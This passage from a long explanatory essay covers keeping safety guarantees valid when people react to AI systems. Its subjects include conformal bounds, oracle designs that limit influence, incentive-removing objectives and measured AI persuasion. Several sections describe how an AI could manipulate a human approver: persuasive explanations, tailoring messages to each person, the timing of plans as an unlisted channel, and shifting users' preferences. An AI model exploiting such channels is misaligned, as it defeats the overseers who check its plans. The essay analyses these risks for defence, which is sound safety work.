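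For a pedestrian, the forecast is a path and the margin is a radius r around it. Together they form a tube, and coverage is the probability that the pedestrian stays inside it for the whole episode. The car plans a route that stays a safe distance from every path in the tube. The credal set contains every distribution that gives the tube a probability of at least 90 per cent, and the car is safe with at least that probability under each of them.

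When pedestrians react to the car, the calculation is circular because the car's plan depends on the radius, the pedestrians' behaviour depends on the plan, and the radius depends on their behaviour.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break this circle by adding an allowance for the next change:

new radius = measured quantile + largest shift the policy change can cause.

The measured quantile q is the radius that conformal prediction gives for the current plan. The largest shift is β times the difference between the old and new plans, where β now limits how far the pedestrian's path can move per unit change in the car's controls. Designers need the radius before they can work out the new plan, so they use a second limit, L_U, on how much the plan can change when the radius changes by one metre. The product κ = β · L_U is the gain of the whole loop, which means that a one-metre change in the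 radius can shift the pedestrian's path by at most κ metres.

If r is the old radius and r′ the new one, the rule becomes r′ = q + κ|r′ − r|. When people have stayed closer to the forecast than the old radius allowed, the radius can shrink, and solving for r′ gives

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

When people have strayed further than the old radius, it has to grow, and the solution is

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ).

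In the paper's quadcopter test, κ was 0.6, the first radius was 8 metres and the first measured quantile was about 1.31 metres. The new radius is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres, which matches the value in the paper. Designers who adopted 1.31 metres would have ignored that the other vehicles might behave differently once this one flew closer to them.

A higher gain makes the radius shrink more slowly and grow by more. In the table below, the middle column starts from a radius of 8 metres with a measured quantile of 1.31 metres. The right-hand column starts from a radius of 1 metre with a measured quantile of 1.5 metres, so people have strayed half a metre beyond that radius.

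| Gain κ | New radius when it can shrink | New radius when it must grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.92 m | 1.56 m |
| 0.3 | 2.85 m | 1.71 m |
| 0.6 | 3.82 m | 2.25 m |
| 0.9 | 4.48 m | 6.00 m |

If κ reaches 1, widening the radius may never be enough, because widening the tube by a metre changes the plan so much that people may move a metre or more in response.

When the process converges, it ends at a self-consistent set. If the assumptions hold, every plan along the way also has a valid guarantee.

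### The car and the quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, neither with real people. The target coverage was 0.9 in both.

In the first, a car drives past a pedestrian who would otherwise walk in a straight line. The car pushes the pedestrian away, more strongly the closer it is. At a distance of 1 unit, the push adds a velocity equal to the pedestrian's normal walking speed. The forecast omits this push by design. The car repeats the episode 1,000 times under each plan before the designers update the radius.

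Two of the comparison rules never updated the measured quantile, and their radii stayed near 0.54. They lost almost all coverage because the pedestrian nearly always left the tube. A third rule remeasured the quantile after every update but left out the allowance for the next change. Its coverage was also close to zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. The full method started from the largest permitted radius, settled near 0.78 and kept its coverage throughout, but the car had to take a slightly less efficient route than it would have with the smaller radii.

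This is good evidence that the allowance is needed, but losing coverage means only that the pedestrian left the tube, which can happen without a collision. This pedestrian leaves it by moving *away* from the car, whereas the dangerous reaction at the crossing is to step in front of a car because you expect it to stop.

In the second simulation, one quadcopter flew among five others with machine-learned control policies. The designers updated the radius after every 200 flights. It fell from 8 metres to 3.82 and then to about 1.02 by the fifth update. If the measured quantile had stayed at 1.31, the radius could not have fallen below that, so the other quadcopters must have strayed less from their forecast paths as the plan changed. The quadcopter's reward for progress towards its goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, more than under any of the other rules.

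None of the rules, even those without a valid guarantee, led to a collision in the test flights. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that all the quadcopters had learned in training to avoid one another, so they hardly reacted to changes in the plan. The second test therefore shows that recalculation can remove unnecessary caution, but it provides little evidence about safety when the reaction is strong.

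### What the method has to know in advance

The guarantee is only as good as the limit β. The paper gives a formula for β based on how strongly each moment of the interaction affects the next, but the result grows exponentially with the length of the episode. A small difference that can grow by 10 per cent at each step can grow more than a hundredfold over 50 steps. The formula may then give a κ above 1, even if real pedestrians react mildly.

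Designers can estimate β from data instead. They try plans for a range of radii, record how far people's paths move, and use the steepest change as the estimate. This is safe in a simulator, but trials with real people would have to include some plans that the method hasn't yet certified.

Any finite β also rules out sudden switches. A pedestrian may wait if the car approaches at 21 kilometres an hour and step out if it approaches at 20, so a tiny change in the car's plan causes a large change in the pedestrian's path. Kosoy's traffic model allows such jumps as long as they stay inside the set, but here a single jump breaks the guarantee.

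The pedestrian in the model also has no memory from one episode to the next, so each path depends on the pedestrian's own intentions and on what the car does during that episode. But a real pedestrian who learned last month that the car always yields will respond differently to the same movements, and β doesn't limit that change. Designers can measure the new habit at the next update, but the bound may be wrong until then.

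The method also needs a first radius that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any plan the car might use. Recalculation therefore starts from the widest kind of fixed bound and narrows it. On a narrow street, a car that must stay several metres from every forecast path may have no route, in which case the process can't begin.

The closed-form rule is proved safe when κ is below 1, but the proof that it converges requires a weaker reaction, with κ below 1/3. The quadcopter test used 0.6. The convergence proof uses the same factor, 2κ/(1 − κ), for growing and shrinking radii. At κ = 0.6 this factor is 3, so the theorem allows the error to triple at each update. While the radius is shrinking, though, the factor is only 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. The quadcopter's radius started far too large and had to shrink a long way, which probably explains why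 it settled although κ was above 1/3. Even when κ is below 1/3, errors in the measured quantile can grow to as much as 1/(1 − 3κ) times their size in the final radius, which is ten times at κ = 0.3.

Measuring rare failures takes a lot of data. The quantile is measured from a finite number of runs, so each guarantee could itself be wrong, with a probability of up to 5 per cent in the experiments. To keep that probability so low, the designers choose a radius that covers more than 90 per cent of the observed paths, or about 94 per cent with 1,000 runs. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, as at the crossing, the paper's formula would require about 150 million runs per update. A tighter calculation, which uses the largest observed error as the measured quantile, reduces this to about 30,000, which is still a lot of encounters with pedestrians for each software change.

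The probabilities of error also add up. After 20 updates at 5 per cent each, the sum is 100 per cent, so designers can no longer be confident that all 20 guarantees were valid. Lowering each probability to 0.25 per cent keeps the sum at 5 per cent but takes about twice as many runs.

### Simulating the reaction first

A robot can also recalculate its bound in a simulator before it moves. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes this for a robot crossing a crowd. The robot first makes a plan as if its forecasts of people's movements were perfect, so this plan has no guarantee. It then simulates many versions of the crowd reacting to that plan, measures the forecast errors, turns them into safety radii and plans again. It repeats this process until the plan and the radii stop changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. It then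 carries out the first few steps of the final plan and starts again.

Nobody has to experience the early plans, and designers don't need a separate limit on how people react, because the simulator takes its place. Huang and colleagues use a standard crowd model in which every simulated person heads for a goal while avoiding collisions. The resulting radii are right for people who behave that way but may be far too small for someone who blocks the robot for fun. The method therefore needs a simulator that reproduces the forecast errors of real crowds.

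Stopping after a set number of rounds also means that the final radii describe how the simulated crowd reacted to the second-to-last plan, while the robot carries out the last one. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that the guarantee holds only if the cycle has converged, and nobody has proved that it generally does. Huang and colleagues make convergence more likely by penalising large changes from one plan to the next. A planner could combine the two methods by using a simulator to find a promising plan and allowing for the shift that the final change of plan might cause.

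Huang and colleagues contrast their method with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the permitted failure rate as results come in. The adaptive method needs neither a simulator nor a limit on the reaction, but it guarantees only that the average failure rate approaches the target over a long time. A robot could meet a 90 per cent success target over 1,000 steps and still fail at each of the first 100, while people are getting used to the robot.

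### Changing people and learning about them

Recalculating the bound works only if designers can learn about people while the system is changing them. Rodemann and colleagues show that this learning and this change work against each other. Suppose a model learns from a sample of n people, and at most m of them change in response to its predictions in each round. The upper limit on the model's error in the wider population then grows with m/n, the largest share who react in a round. Collecting more data lowers the limit to zero only if that share also shrinks to zero.

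Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records from the German Federal Employment Agency. A job centre might predict which newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work and offer training to those at highest risk, which changes the outcome it predicted. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3 per cent) had changed in at least one recorded feature after 14 days. They calculated with 95 per cent confidence that a retrained model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3. (On this scale, a model that gives every outcome a probability of one half scores 0.69.) Sampling error accounted for 0.01 of the 0.3 and the reaction for 0.29.

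Rodemann and colleagues simulated training programmes for between 1 and 50 per cent of job seekers in another sample of 41,585 people, assuming that everyone who took part found work. The limit on the error rose as more people received training. They call the exercise an illustration, because records of real predictions and their effects are rarely available. Some of the 1,816 people would have changed without any prediction. The figures show how quickly the guarantee weakens as more people change, but they don't measure how strongly job seekers react to an algorithm.

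Rodemann and colleagues' advice on retraining differs from the safety-radius method because they assume that the designer keeps retraining on one group of people, whom each round changes further. Under that assumption, their theorems show that the model trained before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee, and that retraining on the changed sample makes the guarantee worse. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead collect new runs under each plan and add an allowance before using them for the next. Rodemann and colleagues also use the changed sample to estimate what share of the population will react. In the German data, 3 per cent of the sample changed, so the share in the population is below about 3.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided the sample is random and the wider population reacts at the same rate. Volunteers in a trial may not meet either condition.

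The policy can also determine which outcomes designers see. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues give an example in which every applicant would repay, but the lender's rule accepts only a tenth of them. Retraining on the accepted applicants seems to confirm the rule and pushes it to its most extreme setting, while complete data would push it the other way. This happens even though nobody in the example reacts to the rule.

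Valdrighi and colleagues give each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities, based on similar applicants whom the lender accepted. In a lending simulation, these ranges narrowed to an average of about 0.16 to 0.24. To calculate them, the lender has to know how fast the probability of repayment can change from one applicant to a similar one, and it can't learn this from the accepted cases alone. When Valdrighi and colleagues halved the assumed rate, the model got closer to the stable solution, although the ranges were no longer guaranteed to contain the true probabilities. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the bound is valid.

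To estimate the missing rate, Valdrighi and colleagues suggest accepting a few applicants at random. A bank can afford some bad loans, but doing the same in the office example would mean carrying out some plans that the approver has rejected as unsafe. It is safer to mix in test plans with known faults and count how many she misses. Suppose she misses 10 per cent under the current version of the system, and the developers believe that an update can add at most 5 percentage points. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, they can promise that at most 1.5 plans in 1,000 will be both unsafe and approved. But if the new version writes more persuasive explanations and she misses 40 per cent, the true figure is 4 in 1,000.

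The developers would have to justify the 5 points, and they can't do it the way they could for the car. Two driving plans differ in speed and steering, and it is reasonable to assume that a small difference has a small effect on where people walk. No comparable measure exists for two versions of a system that writes explanations. They may differ in only a few outputs, but one of those may contain the argument that convinces her to stop checking.

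## Limiting the ways the system can influence people

If developers can't tell how a new version's explanations will affect the approver, they could stop the system from writing explanations. More generally, designers can try to keep the distribution map D nearly flat, so that people behave much the same whichever policy the system follows. A fixed bound that was correct before deployment then stays correct.

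Suppose the approver catches at least 90 per cent of unsafe plans, and strict limits on the system's outputs ensure that no policy can lower this rate by more than 2 percentage points. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, at most 1.2 plans in 1,000 will be both unsafe and approved (0.01 × 0.12). This guarantee doesn't depend on which policy is running, so developers could replace the AI model behind those limits every week without running new trials on the approver, working out what she wants or estimating how far each update will shift her behaviour.

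Such limits could also hold however capable the system is. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats its system as arbitrarily intelligent, because a design that is safe under that assumption is also safe for weaker systems. Limits on influence could help most when a system may find arguments nobody has met before, because learning, game theory and recalculation all work poorly in that case.

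An influence channel is any way the system's outputs or actions can change what people believe, want or do. Designers can narrow these channels by restricting what the system can do. They can also leave the channels open and train the system so that it gains nothing by using them to influence people.

### Short lists of messages

Armstrong and O'Rourke study oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Their low-bandwidth oracle must pick each answer from a fixed list, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". To allow longer answers, designers estimate the length of the shortest message that could manipulate a reader and permit only shorter ones. In the office example, the system might attach one of eight standard messages to each plan, such as "routine change" or "affects customer data".

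A simple calculation illustrates the benefit of a short list. Suppose the system picks one of 2^b messages, which takes b bits of information, and message m leads to a bad response with probability p_m. A bad response might be approving an unsafe plan without reading it. If a computer picked messages uniformly at random, the probability of a bad response would be p, the average of all the p_m. The sum of the p_m is then 2^b × p, and no single p_m can be larger than the sum. Whatever the system picks,

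probability of a bad response ≤ 2^b × p.

With 8 messages and p = 1 in 10,000, the bound is 8 in 10,000. Each extra bit doubles it, so it reaches 82 per cent at 13 bits. At 14 bits, about the information in two typed characters, it passes 100 per cent and is no longer informative. The bound is therefore useful when the system picks from a short menu of messages, but not when it writes prose.

The bound holds even if the system tailors its choice to each person. A tailored message can succeed only if at least one message on the list would work on that person, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the p_m. But tailoring can make the system's success rate reach the bound. Suppose each of the eight messages misleads 1 approver in 10,000, and no approver is vulnerable to more than one message. A system that sends everyone the same message misleads 1 in 10,000, while a system that picks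 the message that works on each person misleads 8 in 10,000.

The risk of manipulation is a reason to ban personalisation. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that a model which has learned a user's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could craft the most persuasive content for that user. It also warns that such systems might gradually shift people's preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

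Statisticians use similar reasoning when an analyst chooses a test after looking at the data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) derives limits from the number of bits needed to describe an output. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) shows that an event that is very rare on fresh data stays fairly rare on data the analyst has already used, if the output reveals little about the data. By analogy, a system that adapts its messages only slightly to each person can gain only a limited amount from doing so.

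### What the bound assumes

The 2^b bound assumes that p describes the people who will receive the messages, in the state they will be in at the time. An approver who knows that the messages are random will ignore them, so designers have to measure p on people who think the messages are genuine and rely on them as much as users will after deployment. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000, designers would need to send about 30,000 random messages and get no bad responses, and some of those messages could do harm.

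The bound also assumes a single exchange. If people remember earlier messages, the system is in effect choosing a whole sequence of messages, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. The table assumes that the system chooses from 8 possible messages in each exchange, and that random messages lead to at least one bad response with probability 1 in 10,000 over one exchange, 2 in 10,000 over two, and so on.

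| Exchanges | Possible sequences | Bound if people forget each exchange | Bound if people remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 2 | 64 | 0.16% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 512 | 0.24% | 15% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.32% | None |

Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn that messages that are safe separately could be dangerous together. Suppose designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but need 10 bits to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second, and the two halves could form a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend checking and rewarding each answer before asking for the next, so that neither oracle can gain from a joint message. The reader still receives all 10 bits, however, so the worst-case bound is as weak as before.

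Trimming a long list of possible messages does little to weaken persuasion. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2019) studies a sender who tries to persuade a rational receiver with only k messages, and proves that one more message raises the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) of the payoff from k messages. A ninth message therefore adds at most 29 per cent, and a 102nd at most 2 per cent. Designers who want to weaken persuasion have to cut the list to a few messages.

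Even one short answer can have a large effect. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and make the answer true. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it.

The strictest restriction bars all contact between the system and the people whose behaviour the bound describes. For example, a colleague could rewrite each plan in her own words before the approver sees it. But the colleague would then see the system's outputs, so the designers would need a bound on *her* behaviour.

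### Counterfactual oracles

Training gives a system an incentive to influence people when the reward depends on what they believe, want or do. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes that dependence. With a small probability, the designers hide the oracle's answer from everyone, which is called an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward.

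Let I be 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The best answer is therefore the expected value of F *given an erasure*. The system gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram in which the actual world has no effect on the reward. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model the system plans with, so nobody has to hide real answers.

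Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The only published prediction that would have come true for that company was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its answers stayed hidden but not when people read them.

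The oracle had no incentive to influence the profits, but its predictions raised them by up to 30 per cent. Its answers also describe the wrong situation for a safety bound, because they describe people who haven't heard them, just as D(π₀) describes people who haven't encountered the new policy.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act. It calls part of the world "delicate" if the right reward for it is hard to define and it is easy to manipulate deliberately, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective gives an action credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. Designers calculate this credit as the reward the action would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action.

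In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1 and the short way would bring 10, but a person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. With a path-specific objective, the calculation assumes the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing has no value and the agent goes the long way. In the office, designers would score each explanation as if the approver stayed as careful as she would be with a standard message. An explanation that made her careless would get no credit for the extra approvals.

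Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a service that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever it shows them. The path-specific objective slowed this drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is therefore safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to be harmful, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. A single example can show that a system is unstable, but they say stability seems hard to prove.

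The 2^b bound helps to show how much removing the incentive might reduce the risk. The factor 2^b allows for a system that always picks the most harmful message. If the choice were unrelated to which messages were harmful, the risk would on average be p, or 1 in 10,000 instead of 8 in 10,000. But usefulness and harm can be correlated even when the system has no incentive to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues mention a user for whom the most interesting content is also the most radicalising. Similarly, the clearest description of a plan may be the one that makes checking it seem unnecessary.

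*MONA* (2025) deals with incentives that build up over many steps. Training rewards each action for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, but not for what happens later. An explanation gets no credit for making the approver more trusting next month unless the overseer thinks that would be an improvement. Manipulation within a single step remains possible, and a persuasive output could also mislead the overseer.

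### Penalties for changing what people want

Designers can also penalise influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They compare the predicted preferences with users' initial preferences and with their "natural preferences", which are those users would have after a series of random recommendations. The recommender then earns rewards for choices that users would value under all three sets.

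The table shows results for simulated users. Each score is the total value of the items users chose, judged by one set of preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced ordinary engagement by about 30 per cent, but users ended up with items they would also have valued without the recommender's influence. A recommender that optimised only for the next choice still shifted users' preferences, though less than the long-term recommender without the penalty.

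These scores come from training with access to the simulated users' true behaviour. In practice, designers would have to train on the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender had a true total score of 15.52, close to the model's estimate of 15.15. The unpenalised recommender had a true total of 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. The model was much less accurate for the recommender that manipulated users, where a safety guarantee would most depend on its accuracy. The penalty is also a soft limit, since enough extra engagement can outweigh it.

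Someone also has to decide which changes count as bad. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them after seeing some. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will show him the theories, because his later enjoyment outweighs his initial dislike. A system that judges by his initial preferences won't, but if he already believed the theories at the start, it would keep showing them to him. The paper compares eight such standards and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, sometimes so cautious that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour.

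A safety guarantee requires only that the risk stays below the limit, so designers can ignore changes in people's behavior that lower the risk, such as an approver becoming more careful.

### Predictors without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system without goals, called Scientist AI. One part generates theories to explain data, and another estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. The system keeps no memory between questions. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question should have only one correct probability, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effects.

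The system can regain that freedom when its predictions affect their own truth. Suppose people ask it how likely a bank is to run out of cash. If the published probability is 0.5 or less, few depositors withdraw their money and the true probability is 0.1. If it is higher, many withdraw and the true probability is 0.9. Either 0.1 or 0.9 would therefore be correct if published, and the system's choice between them largely decides whether the bank runs out of cash.

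The 2025 paper acknowledges this problem and suggests asking what would happen if the answer influenced nobody, for instance because someone deleted it at once. A second copy of the system then estimates whether releasing the answer would cause harm. But if the imagined situation contradicts the data, the probability is undefined and any answer fits.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead treats releasing a prediction as an action with consequences. A released probability should still be correct once people have seen it, like the 0.25 on the sign at the crossing. Both 0.1 and 0.9 pass this test for the bank, but for some questions, such as Perdomo's example, no value does. Program code outside the predictor chooses among the values that pass, using explicit criteria such as safety. If none passes, the code can release the value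 that comes closest. It withholds an answer if the predicted harm is too high. People can audit the criteria for this choice, but the published figure affects depositors as strongly as before.

The 2026 paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically understates danger. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes one such agent, which proposes a software patch while a separate layer compares the patch's predicted consequences with safety thresholds. Those predictions have to include people's reactions. The framework assumes that the causes of future events were already at work in the past. This is plausible for how people come to trust a reliable system, but less plausible for how they respond to a new kind of argument.

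Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem by making their forecasts conditional on the decision they might influence. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases. A forecast of few cases would also be wrong, because the government would do nothing. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. This generally requires the forecast to affect the outcome only through the government's decision. Even then, the usual scoring rules can reward incorrect forecasts, so the paper develops alternatives. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes having several predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so that they can't all gain by steering events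 towards an outcome that is easier to predict.

### Reactions to a system that sends no messages

The car at the crossing sends no messages and has no incentive to change anyone's habits. Pedestrians still learn from its braking that it always yields, and they step out more often. To keep the distribution map flat, designers would have to make the car's driving indistinguishable from a human's or keep pedestrians afraid of it. They could also put up a fence, but that would restrict the pedestrians rather than the car.

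Adaptation can weaken the approver's checks in the same way, since a long run of good plans may be enough to make her trust the system. If growing trust raises p in the 2^b bound from 1 to 10 in 10,000, the bound for eight messages rises from 8 to 80 in 10,000, although the list of messages is the same. Designers who limit messages therefore still have to remeasure p as people get used to the system.

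People can also game a system that gives very short answers, because a limit on what each person receives doesn't limit what a group can learn. A lender that only accepts or rejects gives each applicant one bit of information, but 1,000 applicants who compare their results have up to 1,000 bits about the lender's rule.

### Channels that nobody listed

The 2^b bound counts only the messages that designers know about. Suppose the system can also choose the minute at which each plan arrives during an eight-hour working day. Timing could matter because plans that arrive just before lunch may get less attention. The day has 480 minutes, so the system has 8 × 480 = 3,840 options instead of 8. If a random message at a random minute leads to a bad response with probability 1 in 10,000, the bound is now 38 per cent.

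Designers can keep the system from influencing people through the timing and order of its plans by releasing them at fixed times and in a random order. The content of a plan is harder to limit, because a page of text can carry thousands of bits and the approver has to read it to do her job. A standard form with a few fixed options would help, but only for plans that fit the form.

Methods that remove incentives have the same weakness. To set up a path-specific objective, designers must draw a diagram of what affects what and mark the delicate parts. If they mark the approver's trust in the system but forget her fear of delaying a project, the system can still gain by increasing that fear. Farquhar and colleagues say the main obstacles include choosing the diagram, observing beliefs, and settling the moral question of what to treat as delicate.

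### Lost usefulness

Some systems are useful because they influence people. A medicine reminder that left patients' behaviour unchanged would be pointless. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can use to stop the predicted events from happening. An oracle that answers as if nobody will read its warning can still give a useful warning, but only because the distribution map is not flat, meaning that outcomes depend on what the oracle says.

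Restrictions can also make an honest system less safe. Suppose the approver catches 95 per cent of unsafe plans when the system explains them fully and honestly, and 90 per cent when it can send only standard messages. If 1 plan in 100 is unsafe, restricting the system to standard messages raises the number of unsafe plans that get through from 0.5 to 1 in every 1,000 plans. If the system can explain freely and its explanations are misleading, she catches only 60 per cent, and 4 in 1,000 get through. On average, unrestricted explanations are safer as long as they are misleading less than about one seventh of the time. But a guarantee has to cover the worst case, which is 4 in 1,000 with unrestricted explanations and 1 in 1,000 with standard messages.

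## How strongly people react to deployed AI systems

The value of a restriction depends on how people would react without it. The earlier examples used invented reactions, such as the rise from 0.05 to 0.40 in the probability that someone steps in front of the car. Researchers have measured real reactions among drivers near automated cars, people talking to chatbots and people whose behaviour an algorithm scores. The average reaction in ordinary use is often modest. But a guarantee of at most 1 collision in 10,000 passes depends on unusual people and moments, and few studies are large or long enough to cover them.

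### Drivers around automated cars

Dalrymple and colleagues worry that drivers may become more aggressive around automated vehicles once they are used to them, and cite a 2020 survey in support. In that survey, 998 drivers in China and South Korea reported, on average, that they would be more willing to bully a machine driver than a human one. This is weak support for the worry because the survey recorded intentions at a single time, so it couldn't show what drivers do on the road or whether they change as the cars become familiar.

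Field data show that human drivers behave differently around automated vehicles than around human-driven ones. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched recordings from Waymo's automated cars in American cities for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space just ahead of another vehicle. The vehicle behind was the Waymo car in 706 cases and a human-driven vehicle in 3,172.

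| | Ahead of the Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Suppose designers had used ordinary traffic to set two fixed bounds, with at most 55 per cent of gaps under 10 metres and at most 15 per cent under 5 metres. The first bound would have failed around the Waymo car and the second would have held, because drivers generally left less room but made the most extreme cut-ins less often.

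The gap was still smaller when Alhuraish and colleagues compared cases at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit a car they know will give way, while others correctly judge that its reliable braking makes a short gap less dangerous. They also warn that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may create openings that human drivers don't leave. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, and the study doesn't follow drivers over time, so it can't show whether they grow bolder. The sample is also small for a safety guarantee. Even if none of the 706 cut-ins had ended in a collision, the data would show with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 42 in 10,000 cut-ins do.

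Drivers don't all react to automated vehicles in the same direction. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites an earlier study in which aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive near automated vehicles, but the rest didn't. In a laboratory driving study from *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), one participant reported being "much more careful" around the automated cars and letting them go ahead. If cautious drivers become more cautious and aggressive ones more aggressive, average behavior may hardly change while the risk rises.

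A few people can also create most of the danger. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) reports that when a car with a hidden driver was driven on public roads, so that it seemed driverless, people harassed it in ways that ranged from playful to aggressive. Suppose that at the crossing, 1 per cent of passes involve someone who wants to startle the car. This person steps out half the time, so late that the car hits them with probability 0.05. At all other passes, someone steps out with probability 0.045 and the car hits them with probability 0.002, as before. The risk is then 3.4 in 10,000, more than three times the limit, and about three quarters of it comes from that 1 per cent of passes. Designers who check only how often people step out would miss this, because the overall probability that someone steps out is just under 0.05, inside the original fixed bound.

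### Persuasion when researchers arrange the conversation

The largest experiments on persuasion used paid participants in online surveys. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. The models had instructions to change people's minds, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

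The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points compared with a control group. The August 2024 version moved them by 8.6 points, although the researchers thought the two were the same size and differed only in the later stages of training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, and tailoring arguments to the individual added about 0.4. So an update that kept the same product name made the model over a third more persuasive. A bound based on people's reactions to the older version, plus a 10 per cent allowance, would have been invalid for the newer one.

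The average also hides a large difference between groups. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A bound for the general population could therefore be far too low for people who initially disagree, for whom persuasion matters most.

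*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current models with expert humans in 18,978 conversations. The models moved political opinions by about 14 points, while debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions moved them by 8.3. If designers estimate how far a system could sway an approver by watching skilled colleagues try, they will probably set the limit too low.

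In the same experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 55 words instead of 294 and made it wait about a minute and a half before sending them. It then persuaded no better than the debaters did after coaching, but its effect fell by only about 30 per cent. Shortening messages evidently reduces the effect, but an AI that writes 55 words of free text is still far less restricted than one limited to the eight standard messages in the earlier example.

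A safety bound concerns what people do, and changes in their opinions predict that poorly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. In the office example, the approver most at risk may be one who was already inclined to approve, and asking her what she thinks of a plan may not reveal a change in how she checks it.

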